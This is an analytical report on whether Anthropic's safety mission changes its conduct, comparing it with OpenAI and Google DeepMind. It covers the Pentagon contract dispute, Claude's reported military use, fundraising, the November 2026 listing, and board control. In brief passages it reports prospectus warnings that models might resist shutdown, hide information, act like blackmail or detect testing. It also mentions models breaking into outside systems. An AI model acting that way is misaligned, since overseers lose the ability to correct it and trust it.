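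The refusal is more striking because it came two days after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on the grounds that rivals would carry on. The same reasoning applied to the Pentagon's demand, since a rival could take the contract, and one did. Anthropic kept its restriction anyway. One explanation is that it sees surveillance and autonomous weapons as wrongs it should not take part in, whatever others do, but sees a pause as worthwhile only if it makes the world safer. Another is that losing the Pentagon would hurt it far less than falling behind rivals in building better models. Both explanations could be true, and the dispute offers no evidence for one over the other.

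### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Anthropic's restrictions allowed many military uses. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the applications he was proud of, and promised to keep supplying the military "in the middle of major combat operations".

Claude's role in particular operations is much less certain. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that US forces used it in Venezuela and Iran. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The Hans India adds that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, which helps identify targets in real time. The appeals court did record that the two sides disputed whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way.

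Press reports have also linked Claude to a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, but the link is not established. Claude's presence in a targeting system doesn't show that it proposed the school as a target or handled the information the strike was based on. Anthropic can't point to a public record that rules out either possibility, because the details of such operations are secret.

Amodei has answered that such use did not cross the company's red lines. Under the terms of the exceptions, he is right if a person made the decision to strike, but this shows how little the weapons exception covers. Claude could sort the intelligence, rank the targets and draft the plan, and an officer with a minute to check each target could approve them all. The weapon would not be fully autonomous, but the reliability problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for refusing would be much the same.

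The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in force since 12 November 2026 prohibits ordinary customers from using Claude for battlefield management or for work on targeting or fire-control software. Anthropic may relax these restrictions in government contracts if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy tracker ConductAtlas analysed an earlier version with the same exception in *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), and described it as a two-tier system with Anthropic as the sole judge.

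It is unclear how far Anthropic relaxed its usage terms for the Pentagon. Michael told CNBC in November that the terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, but Anthropic has insisted since February that it objected to only two uses. If Michael was describing the Pentagon's contract, Anthropic sought more restrictions than it told the public. If he was describing the general policy, the military had much wider permission than other customers, and the index's reviewers had some reason to call Anthropic's military engagements "questionable".

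## Capital raising: from private rounds to Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon partly because investors were giving it so much money. Two weeks before the refusal, it raised $30 billion, 150 times the disputed contract's maximum value. A frontier developer depends on such sums to buy computing power. If it turned down a large investor for safety reasons, or accepted less money to keep control of its pace, its mission would be shaping its core strategy.

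### The private rounds

People usually track a private company by its valuation, the value of the whole company at the price investors pay for a share. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) follows Anthropic's valuation through 2025, and Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gives the sums that Microsoft and Nvidia promised in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports Anthropic's largest private round, and Your AI Reference (2026) reports OpenAI's, both of which came in 2026.

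| Date | Company | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion, paid to staff for their shares | $500 billion | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, MGX |
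| November 2025 | Anthropic | Up to $15 billion | About $350 billion | Nvidia, Microsoft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue, MGX |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Include Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $107.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors, Google, Nvidia and others |

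The amounts overlap a little because the May round includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction by Augment, which holds Anthropic stock.

In March 2025, OpenAI raised more than eleven times as much as Anthropic. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, less than the $162 billion OpenAI raised in its two largest rounds. Anthropic's November listing probably put it ahead.

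Many of the investors also sell to Anthropic. When Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to $15 billion, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that Google agreed to buy $30 billion of Anthropic's notes and that Broadcom, a chip designer, agreed to buy $42 billion. Amazon has promised up to $33 billion in total, but Augment notes that some of it depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. If the milestones are commercial, Anthropic has another reason to keep growing quickly.

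OpenAI is funded in much the same way, and Amazon and Nvidia are among its main backers too. A reader could not tell from the list of investors which company was founded over safety concerns.

### The memo on money from the Gulf

For a time, Anthropic turned some investors away. In 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its stake of about 8 percent in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government bought the largest part of the stake, so the exclusion did not cover the whole Gulf region.

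In July 2025, WIRED obtained a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He argued that the region had at least $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. The company was then worth about $61 billion, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*.

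Amodei accepted that the investments would probably enrich dictators. He was not happy about this, but thought it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. He tried to limit the harm by accepting only financial investments that gave the investors no control, though he admitted that they could still gain some influence just by holding out the prospect of more money later. He still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf because that would give authoritarian governments power over AI itself.

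In the memo, Amodei also makes a version of the argument that Anthropic used seven months later to justify dropping its pause commitment. He would have preferred AI companies to stay out of the Gulf together, but since they had not, he thought staying out alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. In both cases, Anthropic favoured a collective restriction, failed to get one, and concluded that it shouldn't accept the restriction alone.

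Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, helped lead its February 2026 round. OpenAI and xAI had both taken money from MGX by the end of 2024, so Anthropic's reluctance delayed its use of Gulf money but did not prevent it.

The distinction between shares and data centres is reasonable. A fund with a small stake and no vote can't direct what Anthropic builds, while a government with a data centre on its territory could seize it or cut off its power. But Amodei justified taking the money by the need to stay at the frontier. If that need can outweigh a concern as serious as enriching dictators, it is hard to say which legal source of money Anthropic would refuse.

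### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic confidentially filed a first draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, days after the $65 billion round. It published the document on 26 October. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and its shares began trading the next day.

Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic sold 956.4 million of these and its founders sold the other 23.6 million, so the company received about $79.4 billion and the founders about $2 billion. Anthropic also placed $26 billion of shares privately with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chipmaker TSMC.

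Whether this was the largest listing ever depends on the overallotment, an option that lets the banks running a sale sell extra shares. Excluding extra shares, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI. Extra shares brought SpaceX's total to $86.25 billion, according to A News, so Anthropic needed about $5 billion from its own option to exceed that.

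OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026. WGCU reports that Altman postponed the listing after the Hugging Face incident, probably until 2027. Anthropic went ahead, although its own models had broken into outside systems that summer. Here too OpenAI was the one that waited, though it may have been more worried about how investors would receive it than about safety.

### About $900 billion in computing commitments

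Anthropic did not need the money to cover past losses. At the end of June, it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, 93 percent of everything it had ever raised. (Headlines about a $104 billion loss in the first nine months of 2026 are misleading. Most of it came from notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules count that as a loss.)

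Anthropic disclosed about $900.9 billion in future costs from purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Other totals in the press are lower because they cover less. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of about $450 billion for cloud agreements alone, while Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the contracts with named suppliers at $637 billion. The largest contracts include $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI subsidiary, $114.5 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times.

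Anthropic can't cancel most of these agreements, and it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If it stopped training a model because of a safety problem, it would still have to pay. Its income is less certain than these payments, because five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and many customers can stop buying at any time.

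About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The table compares that sum with a year's revenue under three assumptions. The first uses third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. The second uses the annual rate of $81 billion that Anthropic had reached by the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Under the third, Anthropic holds back new models and loses a quarter of that revenue to competitors.

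| Assumption | Revenue over a year | Left after the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter pace continues | $68 billion | –$2.7 billion |
| October pace continues | $81 billion | $10.3 billion |
| October pace falls by a quarter | $60.8 billion | –$9.9 billion |

These figures exclude salaries and other costs. But Anthropic's June cash and its share of the November proceeds come to roughly $237 billion, which could cover a $10 billion gap many times over. A pause of several months would hurt the company but not bankrupt it. Anthropic could also use some of the idle training chips to serve customers.

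A long slowdown would be much harder to afford. After the first year, about $830 billion remains to be paid. Spread evenly, that is $92 billion a year over nine years or $138 billion a year over six, and both are more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate. The company has in effect promised its suppliers that it will keep growing, and investors expect the same. They based their hopes for a valuation above $2 trillion on projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

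The listing thus makes it easier for Anthropic to pause briefly, but it also makes a long pause more costly. Amodei emphasised the first effect when he told investors that the money strengthened Anthropic's resolve to do the right thing.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. The board of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and against its stated public benefit. This protects directors who turn down profitable business for good reasons, but it doesn't require them to turn any down. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board balances these interests, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic reckless could not. OpenAI's main company has had the same legal form since October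 2025.

Voting power depends on five classes of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9 percent in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
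| E | Employees other than founders | Limited matters only | No |

Suppose Anthropic delays a model and its public shareholders are angry enough to propose a new policy. Even if all of them except the founders vote for it, the founders can defeat it with the single Class F share. The shareholders can't replace the board either, because the Trust chooses most of its members and the founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. Amazon and Google, which together own 28.4 percent of the stock, can't vote on the policy or the board.

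Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares. The arrangement has no fixed end date, but it lapses about three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three. Judging by the holdings listed in the amended prospectus, the founders own about 13 percent of the company, so their control far exceeds their stake.

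Anthropic's lawyers added the Class F founder share during the months before the listing. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the earliest had no such share, which left the Trust as the main safeguard for the mission.

### Who can override the Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five members, who choose their own successors. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace enough of the directors it appoints to form a board majority willing to dismiss him.

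The Trust was slow to gain that majority. The business ethicist Kingston dates it to 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust had lost its majority by October, because one of its four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three Trust directors and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The Trust could presumably have regained its majority by filling the seat.

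Before the listing, a large enough majority of the investors could also terminate the Trust, according to Fortune (2026). The exact rules were hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

This change favours the mission in one respect, since it takes the decisive power from people who mainly want a return. But the Trust is supposed to watch the founders. If the Trust concluded that they were taking too many risks, it could appoint new directors, and the founders could then ask the employees to help overrule it. Most employees have a lot of money in Anthropic's stock, but they might still side with the Trust, because Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged to charity, and people who give their shares away have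 less reason to protect the price.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its directors have included Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. Their backgrounds don't suggest that they would be especially quick to recognize a dangerous model, though they may be excellent directors.

### OpenAI's foundation and Safe Superintelligence

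In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, and pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff brought him back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen under this structure. He told them it could not, which reassured investors, but a board that can never surprise them with such a dismissal may also be less able to stop a chief executive.

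OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its entire board. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee can halt a release.

On paper, some of these terms are stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against safety even on safety questions, and no public official has a comparable agreement with Anthropic. But nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the OpenAI company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. Fortune quotes a critic who expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure gets in the way of a listing. The same article describes an academic paper's assessment that Anthropic's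 design is the better of the two but does not resolve the conflict between mission and investors.

Safe Superintelligence avoided part of the conflict because it had no product to sell. It reportedly raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, the second round at a $32 billion valuation, and Nvidia's $5 billion followed. Investors accepted that they might wait years for any revenue, which gives the company more freedom over timing than Anthropic has. But its total of about $8 billion is less than an eighth of what Anthropic owes for computing in the next year. A developer can apparently raise billions on a safety mission without a product, but none has yet raised hundreds of billions that way.

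### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of a draft prospectus to risks and 48 to describing its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. SpaceX devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Among other risks, Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways that resemble blackmail. It also concedes that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits how well it can judge their safety.

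Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities. It also says that decisions under its control structure may conflict with investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. After these warnings, a shareholder would have trouble claiming to be surprised by a safety delay.

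Anthropic discloses much less in the draft about what safety costs. It calls the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gives no spending figure. In September, it disclosed separately that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The figure is only a rough guide because it leaves out staff and one week may be unrepresentative, but it suggests that the great majority of Anthropic's research computing serves other aims.

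Other passages show how much the business depends on speed. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' use of its services, and describes a "continuous and overlapping" series of launches as a normal part of being at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", with AI increasingly developing better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The RSP's research threshold is supposed to catch the same development, so a model that crossed it would be a commercial success as well as a warning sign.

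### Amodei's pledge on the day of the listing

At the ceremony that opened trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" and that people will stay in control of them. He said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

Taken literally, Amodei's pledge at the listing goes further than the RSP, because it covers training as well as release and makes no exception for a race with careless rivals. It also goes further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as saying that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but treats slowing down as something for the whole industry. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it explained that its call for pacing mainly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, but the pledge is not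 limited to those models.

But the pledge includes no test, threshold or outside judge, so Anthropic decides for itself when it has enough confidence. Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can sue over false statements that affect the share price, though American courts often dismiss such claims when a promise is this general. The pledge would be stronger if Anthropic repeated it in the RSP and stated a condition for stopping.

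### How much, from whom and on what terms

The mission has not visibly limited how much Anthropic raises, and it may even have helped. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that business customers want models they can understand and control. Investors who agree would see safety as a reason to buy. Other investors care mostly about capability. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told Reuters he expected most of the value to go to "whoever is at the frontier".

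*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that fundraising and competition guide Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The Gulf memo supports this claim for the choice of investors. The 2024 refusal of Saudi money is evidence against the claim, but Anthropic was not selling those shares and gave up no funding.

Anthropic's mission shows in the terms of its listing. Founder control alone is weak evidence of a mission, because Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta and Musk has it at SpaceX. It is much rarer for a trust without a financial stake to elect most of the board, or for seven people to share control equally. Anthropic's founders have also pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, and 5 percent of the company's shares will go to a public benefit fund. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested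 that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation. Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range, and they closed 17 percent higher on the first day, so any discount was too small to notice.

Terms that cost so little can still matter later, if Anthropic wants to hold back a model and its shareholders object. They would protect it less against its suppliers. Amazon and Google can't vote against a delay, but Anthropic owes them more than $220 billion for computing, and would still owe all of it if the Trust chose a new board.

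## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Anthropic's listing raised money from the usual sources, but who controls the company afterwards is unusual. Most of the other cases are similarly mixed, so a single verdict on each leaves something out, but comparing the cases requires one.

In the table, Anthropic counts as different if it differs from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the main measure, in the direction a safety mission would suggest. The difference must also hold on another reasonable measure.

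| Conduct | Main measure | Anthropic's position | Size of the difference | Confidence | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Papers and citations | First, second or third | Depends on the count | Low | No |
| Safety frameworks | Outside grades | Ahead of both | B- against C+ and C | Moderate | Yes |
| Evaluation disclosure | Grade for risk assessment | Level with both | None | Moderate | No |
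| Release pace | Median gap between flagships | Level with OpenAI, faster than Google | 3.5 days longer than OpenAI's, 94.5 shorter than Google's | High for OpenAI, low for Google | No |
| Lobbying | Positions on AI bills | Friendlier to regulation than both | Cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047, which both rivals opposed | High | Yes |
| Military and state contracts | Uses refused to the Pentagon | Gave up the business over two uses, while OpenAI signed | A contract worth up to $200 million | High for the refusal, low for what the contract allowed | Yes |
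| Capital raising | Sums and investors | Similar to OpenAI | $107.3 billion in November 2026, against OpenAI's $122 billion in March | High | No |

Google DeepMind is missing from the last row because it belongs to Google and has no investors of its own.

The verdicts on research and frameworks are close calls. The verdict on research is "no", but Anthropic's lead in interpretability remains after every correction critics have proposed, so someone who cares more about the subject of the research than its volume could change it to "yes". The verdict on frameworks is "yes" because two groups of graders with different criteria both ranked Anthropic first, though SaferAI put it only two points out of 100 ahead of OpenAI.

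The verdict on lobbying would change if it were based on spending alone, because Anthropic's spending would not look unusual. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays Financial Times reporting, puts Google's federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at about $6.5 million, roughly its usual level. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, but both spent far less than Google, and Anthropic ranked second of the three.

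### Publications and policies against business and politics

If Anthropic differed from its rivals in its publications and policies but behaved like them in business and politics, as suspected, the table would have a "yes" for research, frameworks and disclosure, and a "no" for the other four cases. That prediction is right for frameworks, release pace and capital raising, and wrong for the rest. Three correct out of seven is about what coin tosses would give. Changing the verdict on research would raise the number correct to four.

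Lobbying clearly does not fit the pattern. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments, but gave Anthropic no such advice. It also said that the reassuring public messages of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverged from their commercial conduct and their stance on legislation. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic's campaign for regulation is a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. They question Anthropic's motive, but nobody seriously doubts that it has lobbied for regulation.

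The Pentagon refusals count more heavily against the suspicion, because it is mainly about what a company will do when money and powerful customers are involved. Yet Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies in the index that the institute told to establish stronger safeguards for military use. The refusals and this criticism are compatible, since Anthropic refused two uses and allowed a great many others.

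Evaluation disclosure departs from expectation in the opposite direction. Anthropic has no lead over OpenAI in publishing test results or inviting outside testers, though a company with a safety brand should be ahead in both.

Sorting the cases by core and periphery gives a slightly better result. Lobbying is peripheral on that definition, so a difference there is expected, and the number of cases that fit rises to four if frameworks are also treated as peripheral. But the Pentagon refusals become harder to explain away, because the choice of customers is core.

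### Three other ways to divide the cases

Perhaps the suspicion is right that there is a pattern and wrong about where the line runs. There are at least three other places to draw it:

- **Cheap or costly:** Anthropic differs where being different costs little.
- **Visible or hidden:** Anthropic differs where outsiders can easily see what it does.
- **Amount or terms:** Anthropic does about as much of each activity as its rivals, but attaches different conditions to it.

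The table shows which cases each division sorts correctly.

| Conduct | Suspected split | Cheap or costly | Visible or hidden | Amount or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safety frameworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluation disclosure | No | No | No | Yes |
| Release pace | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lobbying | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military and state contracts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
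| Capital raising | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct out of seven | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

A "yes" on research in the first table would add one to each of the first three totals and leave the last unchanged.

Anthropic acts like other developers on release speed and raising capital, where slowing down or raising less would cost it a great deal. It differs from them in its letters about bills and its published framework, which cost little. The Pentagon dispute is the biggest exception to this pattern. The lost business turned out to be small, but Anthropic risked losing far more when it refused.

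Cost has to be judged from what the company knew at the time. Judging it by the outcome would make the refusal look cheap and raise the score to five, but it would also make this division too easy to defend, because nearly any principled act that a company survives looks cheap afterwards.

It is difficult to test whether a safety mission changes visible conduct more than hidden conduct, because all seven cases were chosen for having a public record. Capital raising is the closest to a hidden case, since Anthropic kept many of the terms private until it published its prospectus in October 2026. Release pace is the strongest counterexample, because release dates are public and Anthropic's releases still come about as often as OpenAI's.

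Some good conduct was also invisible to outsiders at the time. Anthropic threw away three days of training in February 2026 and froze its training environments in April, but did not describe either step until the end of August. A company that was careful only in public would have had little reason to take either step.

A company's conduct has both an amount (whether it does something, how much and how often) and terms (the conditions it attaches). The military case fits this distinction best, because Anthropic put its models on classified networks before its rivals did, then gave up the Pentagon's business over what the military could use them for.

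Capital raising fits nearly as well. About a quarter of the $107.3 billion the company raised in its listing and the accompanying private sale came from technology companies, whose shares generally carry no votes, according to Observer. At the offer price, the founders' promised donations would be worth $112 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which is more than the company raised.

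Three other cases fit the pattern well, but less strikingly. Anthropic releases flagships as often as OpenAI, but was the first of the three developers to restrict its strongest model to chosen organisations. It does no more outside testing than OpenAI, but let METR spend eleven weeks studying the pace of its research. It spends an unremarkable amount on lobbying, but asks for stricter laws.

Combined lobbying totals can also mislead. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, adds up lobbying spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. It quotes an advocate of AI regulation who complains that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But it also notes that some companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic's public letters confirm this.

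Research fits the pattern if the choice of subject counts as a term. Anthropic has no secure lead in the volume of its research, but it works on some subjects that rivals have less reason to study. Delaney and colleagues credit its researchers with pioneering "model organisms", which are models deliberately built to behave badly so that researchers can study the problem. Delaney and colleagues thought this work might embarrass a company, encourage regulation or increase its legal liability, and that Anthropic might continue it anyway.

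The safety framework is the worst exception. If the mission worked mainly by setting conditions, Anthropic should have kept its pause commitment above all, because that is the purest condition on development. Instead it removed the unilateral promise in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for a slowdown or pause, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. None committed to going first. Anthropic's framework still gets better grades than its rivals' frameworks, but its position on pausing, the condition that would have restricted it most, is now about the same as theirs.

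### How much a score of six is worth

The score for amount and terms partly reflects hindsight, because nobody set out this division before looking at the cases. The division also stretches "terms" to cover choosing a research topic and supporting a bill, neither of which really attaches a condition to anything. A stricter version would leave out research and lobbying and score four out of five.

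The best of several divisions may also fit partly by luck. If a coin decided whether each case fitted, a division would sort at least six of the seven correctly about 6 percent of the time, and at least one of four unrelated divisions would do so about 23 percent of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real divisions overlap and the cases are connected. Amount and terms still seem to give the best available description of Anthropic's conduct, but that description needs to be tested on evidence that nobody used to construct it.

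### A check from the White House commitments

A study of earlier promises offers a partial test. In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in 2024.

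They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator, for example, was whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company got the point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the ones the two disagreed on.

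The table gives the percentage of indicators each of the three companies met. Red-teaming means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses, and weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Commitment | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 67 | 67 | 33 |
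| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 100 | 71 | 86 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| All commitments | 30 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 76.7 |

OpenAI came first of the 16 companies, Anthropic second and Google third, each one indicator ahead of the next. This order means very little, because the two researchers at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about seven per company, and settling one of those differently could have produced a tie.

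The larger gap is between the leading developers and everyone else. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places with an average of 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Amazon and Meta, both members, scored 66.7 percent, though neither presents itself as a safety company. On this evidence, being a leading developer predicts a company's score much better than having a safety mission does.

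Scores vary far more across Anthropic's commitments than between Anthropic and its rivals. Anthropic got every point for red-teaming and public reporting but none for the commitment to address society's greatest challenges, which covers research on problems like climate change and cancer, training for students and workers, and helping citizens understand AI. No company got the point for helping citizens. Anthropic also missed the points for protecting privacy and for empowering its trust and safety team. OpenAI's scores were uneven in other areas, and it lost points for not reporting its model's limitations or appropriate uses.

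Wang and colleagues single out for praise an Anthropic web page that lists all the company's commitments and what it has done about each. This is more evidence that Anthropic is unusually open about itself as a company. They add that such a page does not establish that the company has kept its promises.

The study has weaknesses as a test. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so where a document is missing, the company may have acted without disclosing it. Companies that made no audio or visual models got full marks for watermarking by default, but removing those four indicators would not change the order of the three companies. The paper's text and tables give different figures for some averages, but the same totals for these three companies.

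The result is evidence against the suspected split. Nearly all the indicators concern testing, reporting, research and security, where Anthropic should lead if the split exists, but it had no lead over OpenAI. None of the indicators measures release pace, military contracts or capital raising, so the study can't show whether business conduct is ordinary.

The result fits more easily with the division by amount and terms. A yes-or-no indicator records whether a company does something at all, and the three companies scored nearly the same on that measure. But a developer that allows three days of outside testing gets the same point as one that allows eleven weeks. Wang and colleagues' scores therefore support the claim that Anthropic does about as much as its rivals and do not test the claim about terms.

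### One company and one year

All seven cases in the first table are about Anthropic. The same few people made most of the decisions, sometimes almost at the same time, as when the company dropped its pause commitment and refused the Pentagon in the same week. The cases therefore provide much less evidence than cases from seven different companies would.

The choice of rivals matters too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind partly share Anthropic's mission, so equal results may hide the mission's effect. Comparing Anthropic with Meta would show a larger difference in many rows. Anthropic scored about twice as high as Meta overall in the July index and 13 points higher on the White House commitments.

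A second safety-branded company, Safe Superintelligence, might also break the pattern. It has raised money fairly conventionally but has chosen to sell nothing until it reaches its goal. Its mission seems to affect whether it sells rather than the terms of sale, the reverse of Anthropic's. The division by amount and terms may therefore describe Anthropic rather than safety missions in general.

The verdicts also depend on the date. The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, as summarised on a Chinese site (*2025年冬季全球AI安全指数报告*, 2025), gave Anthropic the best score in every domain, including risk assessment. Six months later, OpenAI led in risk assessment, although its overall grade had fallen from C+ to C while Anthropic's had stayed at C+.

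At the end of 2025, the table would have shown a "yes" for evaluation disclosure. It would have shown a "no" for military contracts, because Anthropic had not yet refused the Pentagon. If the other verdicts were the same, the split that critics suspected would have sorted five of the seven cases correctly, compared with three now, though the verdict on release pace would have rested on very few dates. The critics' suspicion was reasonable on the evidence they had then.

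Much of the evidence for the division by terms dates from 2026: the restricted release of Mythos, the break with the Pentagon, METR's eleven weeks and the founders' controlling share.

Some of the differences may not last. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, which brought it closer to Anthropic on lobbying. Anthropic's November pause on general releases could lengthen the gaps between its flagships if it lasts long enough. OpenAI also filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and aims to list in 2027, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. Before listing, it will have to publish a prospectus, which will let outsiders compare the two companies' computing contracts and control terms in much more detail.

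## What the pattern shows about mission and strategy

Amount and terms describe Anthropic's conduct but don't explain it. Critics, supporters and the company's leaders have offered several explanations, and most of the facts in the seven cases fit more than one.

### Four explanations

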